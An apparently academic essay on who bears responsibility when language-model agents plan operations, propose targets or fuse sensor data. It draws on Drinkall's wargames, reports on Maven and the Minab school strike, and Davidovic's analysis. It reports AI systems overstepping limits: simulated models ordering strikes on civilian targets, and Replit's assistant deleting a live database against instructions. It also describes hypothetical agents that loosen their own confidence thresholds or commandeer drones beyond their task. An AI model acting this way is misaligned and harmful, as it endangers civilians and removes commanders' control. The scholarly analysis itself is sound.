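A more accurate weapon can still fail the first condition. Suppose an all-human force kills two civilians for every 100 combatants, and a force with agents kills one. If the human force kills 1,000 combatants during the war, 20 civilians die. If the agents find targets so quickly that the force kills 3,000 combatants, 30 civilians die, so civilians are less safe even though the error rate has halved.

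The comparison with humans is also harder for agents that plan or coordinate than for a weapon that hunts tanks. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three language models that are now outdated. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Taken together, the three models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected casualties rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These figures can help an armed force choose between models, but the first condition requires a comparison with human officers in the same crises. For some jobs, such as reconciling thousands of sensor feeds at once, no human staff does anything comparable.

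Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), worry that the second condition leaves the decision to engineers. Experts may honestly believe they did all anyone could reasonably expect, while everyone else disagrees. For this reason, courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on professional opinion. Simpson and Müller do treat the tolerance level as a moral judgement, but "feasible" still sounds like a matter for specialists.

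It is also unclear what feasibility covers for an open-ended agent. An armed force can nearly always lower the risk by removing some of the agent's tools or tasks. If the second condition requires this, it will favour a narrower system, unless the extra tasks themselves make civilians safer. Müller and Simpson's policy memo *Killer Robots: Regulate, Don't Ban* (2014) includes a similar restriction. Remotely piloted weapons protect soldiers just as well, so the memo permits autonomous killing only if there is a compelling military reason, such as a fight too fast for humans, too many machines for them to control, or unreliable communications.

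### Parameters for an agent that takes any order

Simpson and Müller's scheme relies on the boundedness premise when it requires commanders to stay within specified parameters. Those parameters must fall within the conditions regulators had in mind when they set the tolerance level, so someone must be able to say in advance what the system is for. This is easy for the weapons they discuss. They are optimistic about air combat, underwater warfare, and border patrols that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Müller describes a drone permitted to attack anything in an area of ocean where the commander has good reason to expect only the enemy's navy. A commander can tell whether a mission fits such a description, as a truck driver can read a weight limit.

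A weight limit is harder to write for an agent that accepts any task someone can put into words. One approach is to license the agent for a role. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests requiring testers to specify a bounded mission for each agent, and tying confidence in the agent to a specific role, such as advising, planning or coordination. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) borrows a method from self-driving cars, whose developers define the conditions in which a car can drive itself, and proposes a separate risk assessment for every intended use of a general model. But "planning" could mean moving a field hospital or bombarding a town. With narrower roles, regulators would have more of them to assess, and the agent would be less useful to a commander who wants it to do something new.

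Even within a role, a commander may not know which orders are safe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) includes a test that rewords a request without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", and checks whether the agent still succeeds. If success depends on the wording, then the wording is a condition of use, like the weight of a truck crossing a bridge, but the commander isn't told which wordings are unsafe. In the paper's tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

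An armed force could also write the parameters as hard limits, for example by confining the agent to one valley and preventing it from sending coordinates to the artillery. The commander can't break these limits by accident. They work like the bridge's standard because they define where the agent may operate, but they don't specify how often it will make mistakes inside the valley, as a standard like the drug's would.

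The authorities could also license the agent for any lawful order, which would be like approving a drug for whatever is wrong with the patient. No lawful order would then count as misuse, so the commander's share of the duties would almost disappear. If people died because nobody had tested the agent on the task it was given, we could fairly blame the authorities for licensing it so broadly.

Simpson and Müller's scheme therefore doesn't automatically leave a gap when nobody can write useful parameters. A commander who strays outside narrow parameters is blameworthy, and so is an authority that approves absurdly wide ones. The scheme fails to assign blame only if the parameters looked reasonable to everyone and turned out not to be. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that this case can be ruled out. They accept that some gaps in blame are tolerable if there are reasonable standards of care,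 but argue that the question at issue is whether anyone can set such standards for AI, as they do for bridges. *Assured autonomy* (2025) goes further, warning that giving control to a generative model is dangerous if people can't model, limit and monitor its rare failures. On that view, an authority that licensed such a model anyway would have little excuse.

### Does an agent choose its own ends?

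Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges, but Sparrow compared them to children, who make choices of their own. Simpson and Müller conjecture that which comparison fits a system depends on whether it can decide on its own ends. A system that is like a bridge may perform computations that amount to weighing reasons, but its programmers have set its ends and it can't revise them. Simpson and Müller add that their argument doesn't depend on this conjecture.

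A language-model agent is hard to classify. Davidovic imagines one with orders to maintain air superiority over a sector. It might give itself the sub-goals of watching the sector, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. If "ends" means final goals, the agent is on the same side of the line as the bridge, because it didn't choose air superiority as its goal. But the commander chose that goal, not the programmers, perhaps that morning, long after the regulators had set the tolerance level. An agent that doesn't choose its final goals can therefore still lack the fixed purpose that makes it possible to set a standard for a bridge.

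Final goals are also hard to separate from sub-goals. Moving a drone to see behind a hill is only a sub-goal. But an agent ordered to keep a road safe also has to work out what "safe" means. Closing the road would work if "safe" means that nobody gets hurt, but not if it means that convoys get through. An agent that picks one of these meanings has settled part of the goal. Davidovic describes this as reconceptualising the commander's intent.

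Simpson and Müller wanted the line to mark the point at which engineers or operators lose the influence that makes them responsible for a system. People can lose that influence even if the system never adopts a new final goal. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. We can see that the instructions failed without supposing that the assistant had a final goal of its own. How reliably an agent's sub-goals stay within its orders seems a better guide to influence than whether it chooses its final goals, and engineers can try to measure that reliability.

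### Handing over the keys

Simpson and Müller do not need the conjecture because they think deployers would be responsible even for a machine that partly chose its own ends. They accept that children sometimes create a real responsibility gap. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it. But Simpson and Müller hold Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed.

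Simpson and Müller add a case where nobody intends any harm, since Kony's wanting those killings might seem to explain the difference. Learner drivers have to practise, but it is negligent to let one drive alone, and that negligence makes whoever allowed it responsible for the result, even if the learner could almost drive. The same applies to an armed force that gives weapons to a machine that is almost competent to use them.

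This argument requires a much weaker assumption than the boundedness premise. Someone who lends a car to a learner who hasn't yet shown that they can drive is negligent, even without knowing all the ways the learner might crash or how likely each of them is. Similarly, a commander who gives an agent a dangerous task without good evidence that it is competent for that task is negligent, whatever the agent then does. Not knowing the odds is no excuse, because the commander had a duty to find out. This conclusion is close to that of Wood (2024), who argues that one or more people are almost always responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. But Wood's claim also covers reasonable deployments, which an argument from negligence can't cover.

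Foresight still plays some part. Simpson and Müller say that people who send out child soldiers know what is likely to happen, and anyone can see that a rifle or a car is dangerous. An officer who connects an agent to village loudspeakers may not think of them as dangerous. But Simpson and Müller's principle concerns handing over tools that require competence, and an armed force can list the tools it gives an agent even if it can't list the tasks. It could then ask what might go wrong if each tool were used incompetently. This would probably reveal the danger of the loudspeakers, though it could miss a harmful plan that combined several harmless tools.

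A learner may also drive with an instructor in the car. Davidovic doubts that a human could do this job for an agent that fuses battlefield data, because the agent makes too many decisions too quickly, and any human oversight would have to go through another AI system. That system would then be the instructor, and someone would have to establish its competence too.

Letting some systems, such as Donovan, plan a real operation alone would plainly be negligent. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College wargame in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. When the players noticed this half an hour later, one of them still objected that "the machine said it was okay." But GPT-4o is far behind current models, and the argument must also hold for better agents.

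### Agents that are more reliable than people

On Simpson and Müller's account, the driving test establishes that a learner who passes is now responsible for their own driving. When an agent passes a test, its deployer is no longer negligent in giving it the task, but the agent doesn't become responsible and nobody else takes over the blame. The negligence argument therefore applies only to agents that aren't competent. If agents become safer than people, the deaths they still cause fall into the blameworthiness gap. The deployer did nothing wrong but must still answer for the decision to use the agents, as the drug company must for selling mefloquine.

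Failing to develop or use autonomous weapons could even be negligent. The Müller and Simpson memo says that, other things being equal, failing to develop them is negligent in the same way as sending infantry to fight without helmets. Its argument is mainly about soldiers' lives, but the second risk condition suggests a similar point about civilians. If an agent would put civilians at less risk than people would, an officer who leaves the job to people has to justify the additional deaths.

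An open-ended agent, however, can be more reliable than people on average and still be incompetent at some tasks. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Suppose an agent does better than human staff on 95 kinds of task and much worse on five. If the commander knows which five, giving one of them to the agent is negligent. If nobody has identified them, the commander may reasonably trust the agent's record, give it one of the five and cause deaths that a human officer would have avoided. Engineers or regulators are then to blame if they could have found the weakness with reasonable effort, but otherwise nobody is.

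The civilians in this last case seem to be in the position of Lenman's million, who face more danger so that others can face less. Simpson and Müller could reply that nobody knew beforehand which civilians would face more danger, so each had reason to accept the agent for its lower average risk. This is a good reply for a drug, because regulators can estimate the average from patients who have already taken it. It is weaker for an open-ended agent, whose future orders may not resemble those in its tests.

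## Agents that draft plans and propose targets

A planning agent produces text, such as a draft operations order or a ranked list of sites to bomb, and people decide what to do with it. An armed force can set a hard limit that stops the agent from carrying out its own proposals, but this doesn't narrow the range of bad proposals it might make. A deployer who has to justify fielding the agent needs some idea of what those bad proposals will be like.

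### What the Pentagon is building and using

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made Agent Network one of seven priority projects in the AI strategy it issued in January (Department of War, 2026). It launched the project on 25 June with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". In the release, the department promises that the network will not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders will make every decision.

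This promise covers the final choice. If an agent reduces thousands of intelligence reports to four options, the commander chooses among the four and may never learn of a fifth. So a deployer has to know what the agent tends to leave out as well as what it tends to propose.

There is little public evidence on either point. The release promises rigorous testing but gives no results. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects and had not commented on their status by August.

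Staff can also build agents themselves. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026) relays a Pentagon source's claim that military and civilian personnel made more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents within five weeks of getting a Google tool for building them, for jobs from analysing images to drafting reports. Everyone who puts such an agent to work is a small-scale deployer and knows what they asked it to do, but an officer who relies on its report may not know that an agent wrote it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme who said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

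The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Thunderforge, an older planning project, to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025, for initial use in the Indo-Pacific and European commands. According to Drinkall, the system takes in operational data, drafts plans and orders, and plays out possible courses of action in automated wargames.

Planning teams using it finished their mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an item on the site Breaking Defense. The summary credits the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it, and the same item promotes an eBook by Scale AI, so the figure is best treated as the vendor's. Even if accurate, the result describes the average speed and quality of one stage of planning, and an average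 can hide the worst plans, which a deployer also has to worry about.

The Maven Smart System is a platform, built by Palantir, on which staff combine intelligence and manage targets. It grew out of a project that began in 2017 to spot objects in drone video. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. He said that they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were the right ones. Maven had over 50,000 users when Stanley testified and, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, over 100,000 by September.

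Stanley's statement does not mention a language model in targeting, but press accounts do. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

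The difference matters for the boundedness premise. If a model only ranks sites that people have already entered in a database, its deployer can know every site it might propose. If it also finds new sites in intercepted messages and satellite images, nobody can list every possible site beforehand. The two accounts don't show which of these Claude was doing.

Maven's older image-recognition software is easier to assess. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. These results are poor, but a deployer can use them to predict what kind of mistake the software will make and how often. A similar figure for a language model's proposals would depend on what people ask it to propose.

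### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. It attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. By March, the US military's own inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the strike, according to officials who spoke to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

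The inquiry then slowed. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that military leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an error. The Pentagon had published no findings by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

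Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who described the unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes's report of their account, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven included the site among its recommended targets on the first day. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site before the strike. CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, adds in its summary, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

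None of these accounts shows that a language model contributed. Maven contains a lot of other software, so its recommendation of the site is not evidence that Claude was involved. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, does list Claude alongside Maven as a suspected system, but labels the entry an allegation.

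If Bloomberg's sources are right, Minab is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because a human analyst who recommended the site from the same record, with no sign that it was outdated, might well have had an excuse too. It is a better example of the problem of many hands, since the people to question are those who left the 2019 note where nobody would find it, those who decided to strike without a civilian-harm assessment, and those who could have ordered a new look at the satellite images.

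Minab does show how a deployer can be wrong about what a system does. According to CCTV, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Each side seems to have thought that this check was someone else's job. A list of the harmful things Maven might do would probably have missed the problem, because the harm came from Maven not doing something that some of its users thought it did. The 60% figure for image recognition wouldn't have revealed it either. Under Simpson and Müller's division of duties, whoever fielded Maven should have decided who would check the age of the records.

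### Ninety simulated wars

Drinkall's experiment of October 2025 better shows what language models propose when put in charge of a war. He tested off-the-shelf versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, without any military training. In each simulation, the same model played six fictional nations. The simulation began with one of them, Oceana, launching a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland, and ran for 14 turns. On every turn, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a fixed menu of 30. After each turn, a model was given a separate prompt to summarise events for the next one.

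The options ranged from peace talks and sanctions to 15 kinds of air strike. Five kinds hit military targets, such as airbases. Five hit "dual-use" targets, such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The other five hit purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, setting ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and changed nothing else about the story.

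The *civilian target rate* is a model's average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulated war, with all six nations added together. The *dual-use target rate* is the same average for dual-use targets. Despite their names, neither is a share of the strikes. The two rates differ in legal weight. Deliberately attacking a civilian object breaks the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. The law has no separate category for dual-use objects. A power plant either is a military objective or isn't, depending on the circumstances, so a high dual-use rate means many decisions that need careful legal review.

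| Model | Civilian strikes per war (95% interval) | Wars with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per war | Turns 1–4 with a civilian strike | Turns 10–14 with a civilian strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | about two-thirds | 17.43 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | about one-third | 16.83 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | about one-sixth | 14.77 | 0% | 12.7% |

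All three models ordered strikes on civilian targets. Llama was more likely than the other two to order at least one in a war, but in the average number of such strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. The models hardly differed in their strikes on dual-use targets. The region where the story was set had no detectable effect on strikes on civilian targets, but it did affect strikes on dual-use targets. Gemini ordered 1.82 times as many of these in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, with the same story.

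Civilian strikes were spread unevenly across the wars, which the averages don't show. Gemini's average of 0.90 per war means 27 civilian strikes in 30 wars, but all of them occurred in about five wars, at about five strikes each. By the same calculation, Llama made about 104 strikes in some 20 wars, also about five each. The models seem to differ mainly in how often their wars include any civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those wars include.

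This makes the danger easy to miss in a small trial. A tester who ran Gemini's war ten times would have roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing no civilian strike, and one who ran all 30 wars but stopped each after the fourth turn would have seen none.

Drinkall cautions that half the options on the menu were air strikes, which may have pushed the models towards violence. The casualty scores, which rose as the wars went on, are useful only for comparing the models with each other, because they come from a few of the deadliest recorded attacks on each kind of target. Drinkall adds that newer models may do much better.

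### What a deployer can learn from the range

The experiment satisfied most of the boundedness premise by design, because the models could choose only from a menu of actions that Drinkall had written. The only unknown was how often they would choose each action, which varied with the model, the length of the war and, for dual-use targets, the name of the region.

An agent like Thunderforge has no such menu. It writes its own courses of action, and a commander might ask it for an evacuation, a blockade or a way to hold a river line through the winter. The intervals in Drinkall's results show how much the average might move if someone ran the same crisis again, but they don't cover a different crisis. A deployer therefore can't take the lowest or highest figure as a limit on what the agent will do in a blockade.

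The deployer does learn from such an experiment, however, that a model can endanger civilians without mistaking a target for something else, such as a school for a barracks. Drinkall's menu described the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", and it described most of the other civilian strikes just as plainly, so the models that chose these strikes had not misidentified anything. A trial that counts only misidentified targets would miss this kind of failure, as it would for Himmelreich's patrol drone.

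After these results, a deployer of one of the three models could hardly claim that unlawful proposals were unforeseeable. That is enough to make the deployer answerable, and anyone who used such a model for targeting without guarding against those proposals would probably be blameworthy too. The results are less useful for judging a deployer who took precautions. Deciding whether the remaining risk was reasonable would require knowing how often bad proposals get past those precautions in the agent's actual operations.

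### The human staff officer

Defenders of the no-gap view have a good reply to this, which is that nobody can list what a human staff officer will propose either. A staff officer takes orders in ordinary language, works out what they require and sometimes comes back with a plan that surprises everyone. Commanders have relied on such people for centuries. When a plan turns out badly, people may argue at length about whose fault it was, but nobody concludes that responsibility has disappeared because the officer's proposals could not be listed in advance.

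This answers anyone who argues that nobody is responsible for an agent simply because nobody can list its behaviours. If open-endedness alone caused a responsibility gap, every headquarters would have one, because nobody can list everything a human officer might do either. But a commander has other grounds for relying on an officer, and anyone who makes this comparison must show that a commander has the same grounds for relying on an agent.

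An officer who proposes a plan shares responsibility for it with the commander who approves it. Suppose an officer proposes bombing a depot and doesn't mention that families are sheltering there, because the officer never read the report about them. The commander has good reason to trust the officer and approves the strike. The officer is to blame for the deaths. The commander did not need to foresee this failure, because the officer can be held responsible for it.

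Now suppose an agent had the same report and left it out. The commander has the same good reasons for trust as before, but there is no officer to blame. This fits the definition of a responsibility gap, unless the officer's share of the blame passes to someone else. The human case avoids a gap without relying on the boundedness premise partly because it includes an additional responsible person, so it can't show that a case without that person would also avoid one.

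Under Simpson and Müller's argument about learner drivers, the deployer takes on the officer's share of the blame only if there was no good evidence that the agent was competent. If the agent had handled thousands of reports correctly, nobody is to blame. The families would then have lost something when the agent replaced the officer, because they could have blamed the officer.

They would not have lost it in every case. If the report had never reached the headquarters, the officer would have been as blameless as the agent. By this comparison, the gap arises only when an agent fails in a way for which people would blame an officer, and its deployer had good reason to trust it. How common such cases are depends on how agents fail. An agent doesn't get bored and skip a report, but it may omit one for reasons that nobody can reconstruct.

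Armed forces can also punish the officer, and the threat of punishment helps a commander predict what the officer will propose. A commander can't list an officer's future proposals but can be fairly sure that an attack on a refugee camp won't be among them as a routine option. Most officers would be appalled by the idea, and the rest would expect a court martial. The threat also works in situations nobody has foreseen, because an officer considering something new can ask whether it would be a crime.

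Developers try to achieve something similar by training models to avoid harmful output, and armed forces can withdraw an agent or demand changes to it. These measures have an advantage over punishment because a change to the system can reach every user, whereas punishing one officer affects that officer and whoever hears about it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that after the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for errors that human reviewers missed. The source is a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the findings it relays.

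We don't know whether training restrains a model in new situations as reliably as conscience and the fear of a court martial restrain an officer. The models in Drinkall's experiment had whatever safety training their makers had given them, and they still ordered strikes on civilian targets. This is only limited evidence that training is less reliable, because people who play a wargame don't face a court martial either, and some of them might also bomb a fictional hospital. Testing this would require human officers to play the same simulated wars, which Drinkall suggests as future work.

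Finally, commanders know how officers go wrong. They can often tell when someone is exhausted or out of their depth. An officer who can plan a difficult river crossing can usually be trusted with a supply schedule. The officials who spoke to The New York Times about Minab thought the likely cause was a human error common in wartime. The error happened even though it was familiar, but its familiarity makes it easier to say who was at fault. Everyone in targeting knows that records go out of date, so checking them is part of the job.

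Language models have made mistakes that would be strange in an officer. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test called HalluLens, in which models that are now old invented answers up to 94% of the time when asked about things that don't exist. An officer asked for the position of a nonexistent brigade would normally say they had never heard of it. Drinkall also cites a wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models differed from national security experts in how aggressive their choices were. So a commander's experience of people is an uncertain guide to what an agent will propose.

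However, strange errors can become familiar. Once an armed force knows that a model's output can include brigades that don't exist, it can require a second source for every unit in that output, and a deployer who neglects this is as much at fault as one who ignores the age of the records. This seems to be the best version of the comparison with staff officers. Commanders learned from long experience how officers fail, and deployers could learn about agents in the same way.

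For this to work, the agent has to remain the same long enough for people to learn about it. A staff officer changes little from year to year, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the January strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. On 1 May the department also increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In Drinkall's experiment, switching from Gemini to Llama under the same instructions raised the share of wars with civilian strikes from a sixth to two-thirds. A headquarters that has worked with one model for a year may know how that model fails but know little about its replacement.

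The officers in a headquarters also differ from one another, so one may catch what another has missed. Their mistakes don't usually coincide, which is part of why a human staff is predictable as a group. If every desk uses the same model, the same weakness can appear at all of them at once.

A sensible commander gives a newly arrived officer small tasks and reads the first drafts closely. The deployer of a planning agent can do the same with each new model by setting it problems from past campaigns, comparing its answers with what human staff proposed, and confining it to supply planning until it has a record. The deployer would then have the same kind of reasons to trust the agent as a commander has to trust an officer, and wouldn't need a list of everything the agent might propose. If the department replaces the model before anyone can build up such a record, the department is responsible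 for not knowing what the new model will propose. If a short trial would have exposed a bad plan, the people who set the replacement schedule are then more to blame for it than the commander who received the model.

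## Agents that task sensors and combine their reports

Before a headquarters can choose a target, someone has to work out what is on the ground. Armed forces do this through data fusion, which combines reports from sources such as drone video, radar, intercepted calls and informants into one account of what is where. The reports arrive at different rates, vary in reliability and often conflict. For example, if radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 mph and a camera shows one moving at 38 mph, whoever combines the reports has to decide whether there is one vehicle or two.

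Davidovic argues that armed forces can't justifiably give this work to language-model agents when lives depend on it, because the agent would make most of the choices that determine which target gets hit. A commander who reads a draft plan knows it is a proposal, but a mark on a map showing that a truck is empty looks like a fact, even though an agent may have discarded two reports before putting it there.

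### A hostage in one of several trucks

In Davidovic's main example, a commander thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the system, in ordinary language, to find out which. An agent could search all the available sensor data, find that three cameras had picked up a small amount of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and name the most likely truck along with its reasons.

A conventional system couldn't accept this request unless its developers had prepared it to look for hostages. It also needs every report to use the same coordinates and consistent labels. Davidovic thinks that when sensors disagree, it would probably show the output with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agreed. Developers could in theory have trained a more flexible system on records of what commanders had found important, but she doubts that enough clean data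 exists.

*Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (Seapower, 2026), a press release from the defence company Anduril, describes a system that combines sensor reports for a fixed purpose. A sonar on the seabed detects an underwater drone in a channel and sends the drone's track to Anduril's software, and a naval operator sees it on a screen seconds later. The release mentions medium and large drones, so a buyer would know to ask how often the sonar misses small ones.

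In the truck example, an agent makes choices that developers would otherwise have made in advance. If a tarpaulin covers one truck, the agent might send a drone for a closer look, switch to an infrared camera or search the intercepted calls. It then has to decide whether its confidence is high enough to act on, since 70% might be enough to keep watching a truck but not to attack it. It also decides whether to ask a person before continuing.

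### What Lattice does and doesn't show

Davidovic models such a system on Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting sensors and weapons. Lattice translates data from different devices into a common form, filters out noise and shows the operator a single picture. It can also recommend sending a drone to collect more information, and pass orders to connected equipment. But Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language-model agent. Most of her cases describe what armed forces could do with such agents, and she says it is unclear how far they have put these uses into practice.

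Anduril has since advertised for engineers to build such agents. Its *AI Sorcerer* (2026) is a job advert from May for someone to expand the ways agents can interact with Lattice. Its *Software Engineer, Agent Platform* (2026), from July, describes a team that builds generative AI into Lattice for uses including mission planning and "battle-space understanding". The adverts are evidence that the company is developing such agents, but not that any armed force relies on one for data fusion. Kong (2026) reports in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* that Chinese researchers say their AI "brain plus tool army" for satellite targeting overcomes obstacles without human intervention.

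If Anduril puts an agent at the centre of Lattice, many soldiers will depend on it. The US Army's new command system is built on Lattice. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes the system as joining more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. In October the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend it, according to Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years to* (2026).

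Conventional fusion also leaves out information. Lawrence recalls that during a desert test of the Army's system in July, soldiers were using new drones that weren't yet connected to it. Someone could have given the commander a list of those drones, but it is harder to list the reports that an agent received and left out.

### Four features and the boundedness premise

The boundedness premise claims that the possible behaviours are limited, that the deployer knows what they are, and that the deployer knows how likely they are. Each of the four features that Davidovic thinks make agents useful for fusion threatens one of these claims, though she doesn't discuss the premise under any name.

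Her first feature is *initiative*. An agent can task sensors without returning to its operator, and can change how sure it must be of an identification. She imagines one that remembers how the shade of a tree altered an enemy vehicle's colour, and therefore accepts a poorer match the next time. This mainly threatens the deployer's knowledge of the odds. Suppose the developers require 95% confidence and the system's confidence scores are accurate. On average, at most one identification in 20 will be wrong. If the agent may go down to 70% whenever it attributes a poor match to shade, up to three in ten of those identifications could be wrong. The overall error rate now depends on how often the agent makes the exception, and nobody has set that frequency in advance.

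*Interpretation* is the ability to draw conclusions from unsorted, unlabelled material. For example, a drone might show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks. A conventional system might average the figures or drop one, but an agent could treat the mismatch as a clue. This makes it harder for the deployer to know the agent's possible behaviours. The answer to the commander's question will still be one of the trucks, but nobody can list the kinds of clue that might lead the agent to the wrong one. The agent also has to interpret its own rules. If its instructions tell it to consult a person about uncertain cases, the language model determines which cases count as uncertain.

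An agent that divides its task into *sub-goals* may do things that weren't part of the task as the commander understood it. It might look for the hostage by taking a drone from a supply convoy, which then drives into an ambush. A deployer listing the dangers of a truck search would include naming the wrong truck, but probably not leaving a convoy unprotected. Sub-goals therefore threaten the claim that the possible behaviours are limited, unless engineers impose a hard limit on which drones the agent can move.

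Davidovic's fourth feature, *dynamic memory*, lets an agent use earlier observations to judge new ones. An agent that rated an area as low-threat six hours ago might raise the rating because new radar data resembles what it recorded before an ambush. It can therefore respond differently to two scenes that look the same to an observer, who may not know whether it has made a mistake or remembered something useful. Dynamic memory also threatens knowledge of the odds, since a test measures how an agent behaves with the memory it has at the time. If ten headquarters install the same agent, after a few months they will have ten agents with different memories, and a test of one will be weaker evidence about the other nine.

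### Whose intent explains the strike?

Davidovic thinks these features move authority from people to the agent. This includes the authority to make morally important choices and the authority to form the beliefs behind them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Which target an armed force strikes, and when and how, depends mainly on the aims of the operation and on the data about possible targets.
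2. When an agent does the data fusion, it interprets the aims by turning them into sub-goals, and chooses which data to collect, trust and pass on.
3. The agent does this in ways that vary with its memory and the situation, and that neither its developers nor the commander settled beforehand.
4. Therefore neither the developers' intent nor the commander's intent sufficiently explains why the force struck this target.

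Suppose the agent reports that the hostage is in the third truck, and the commander orders an attack on the others, killing the hostage, who was in one of them. The developers wanted accurate identifications, and the commander wanted the hostage alive. An explanation of the death would have to include why the agent treated a patch of blue on the third truck as clothing.

Davidovic adds that a requirement of human judgment is worthwhile only if that judgment helps explain and justify what happened. A human act can be necessary for the outcome without meeting this condition. She concludes that agents used for data fusion in targeting can't meet the requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that governments have been negotiating for autonomous weapons.

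"Sufficiently explains" in the fourth step differs from "part of the explanation" in this requirement. The commander's order explains why the agent was comparing trucks, so it is part of the explanation even if it isn't sufficient. Davidovic can reply that she means the main factors, the ones people would mention first if asked why events turned out as they did. But the agent's choices will then explain more in some cases than in others. If every camera had a clear view of the hostage in the third truck, almost any method of combining the reports would have identified that truck. The agent's choices matter most when the evidence is thin and contradictory, which is also when a headquarters would most want its help.

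Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer and the commander to a prosecutor. The officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder, and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, and months later the suspect turns out to be innocent. The prosecutor signed the charges, but anyone who wants to know why an innocent person faced trial has to look at what the officer included and omitted.

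The comparison explains the charge well, but the officer is to blame in that story, so it isn't a case without a culprit. The problem arises when an agent replaces the officer, as when one leaves a report out of a target proposal. Even in the original story, the prosecutor may share the blame if they never asked about an alibi, because everyone in criminal law knows what one is. A commander can likewise ask which trucks the agent couldn't see properly, but may not know to ask whether it had relaxed its standards because of a tree.

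### Three objections and her replies

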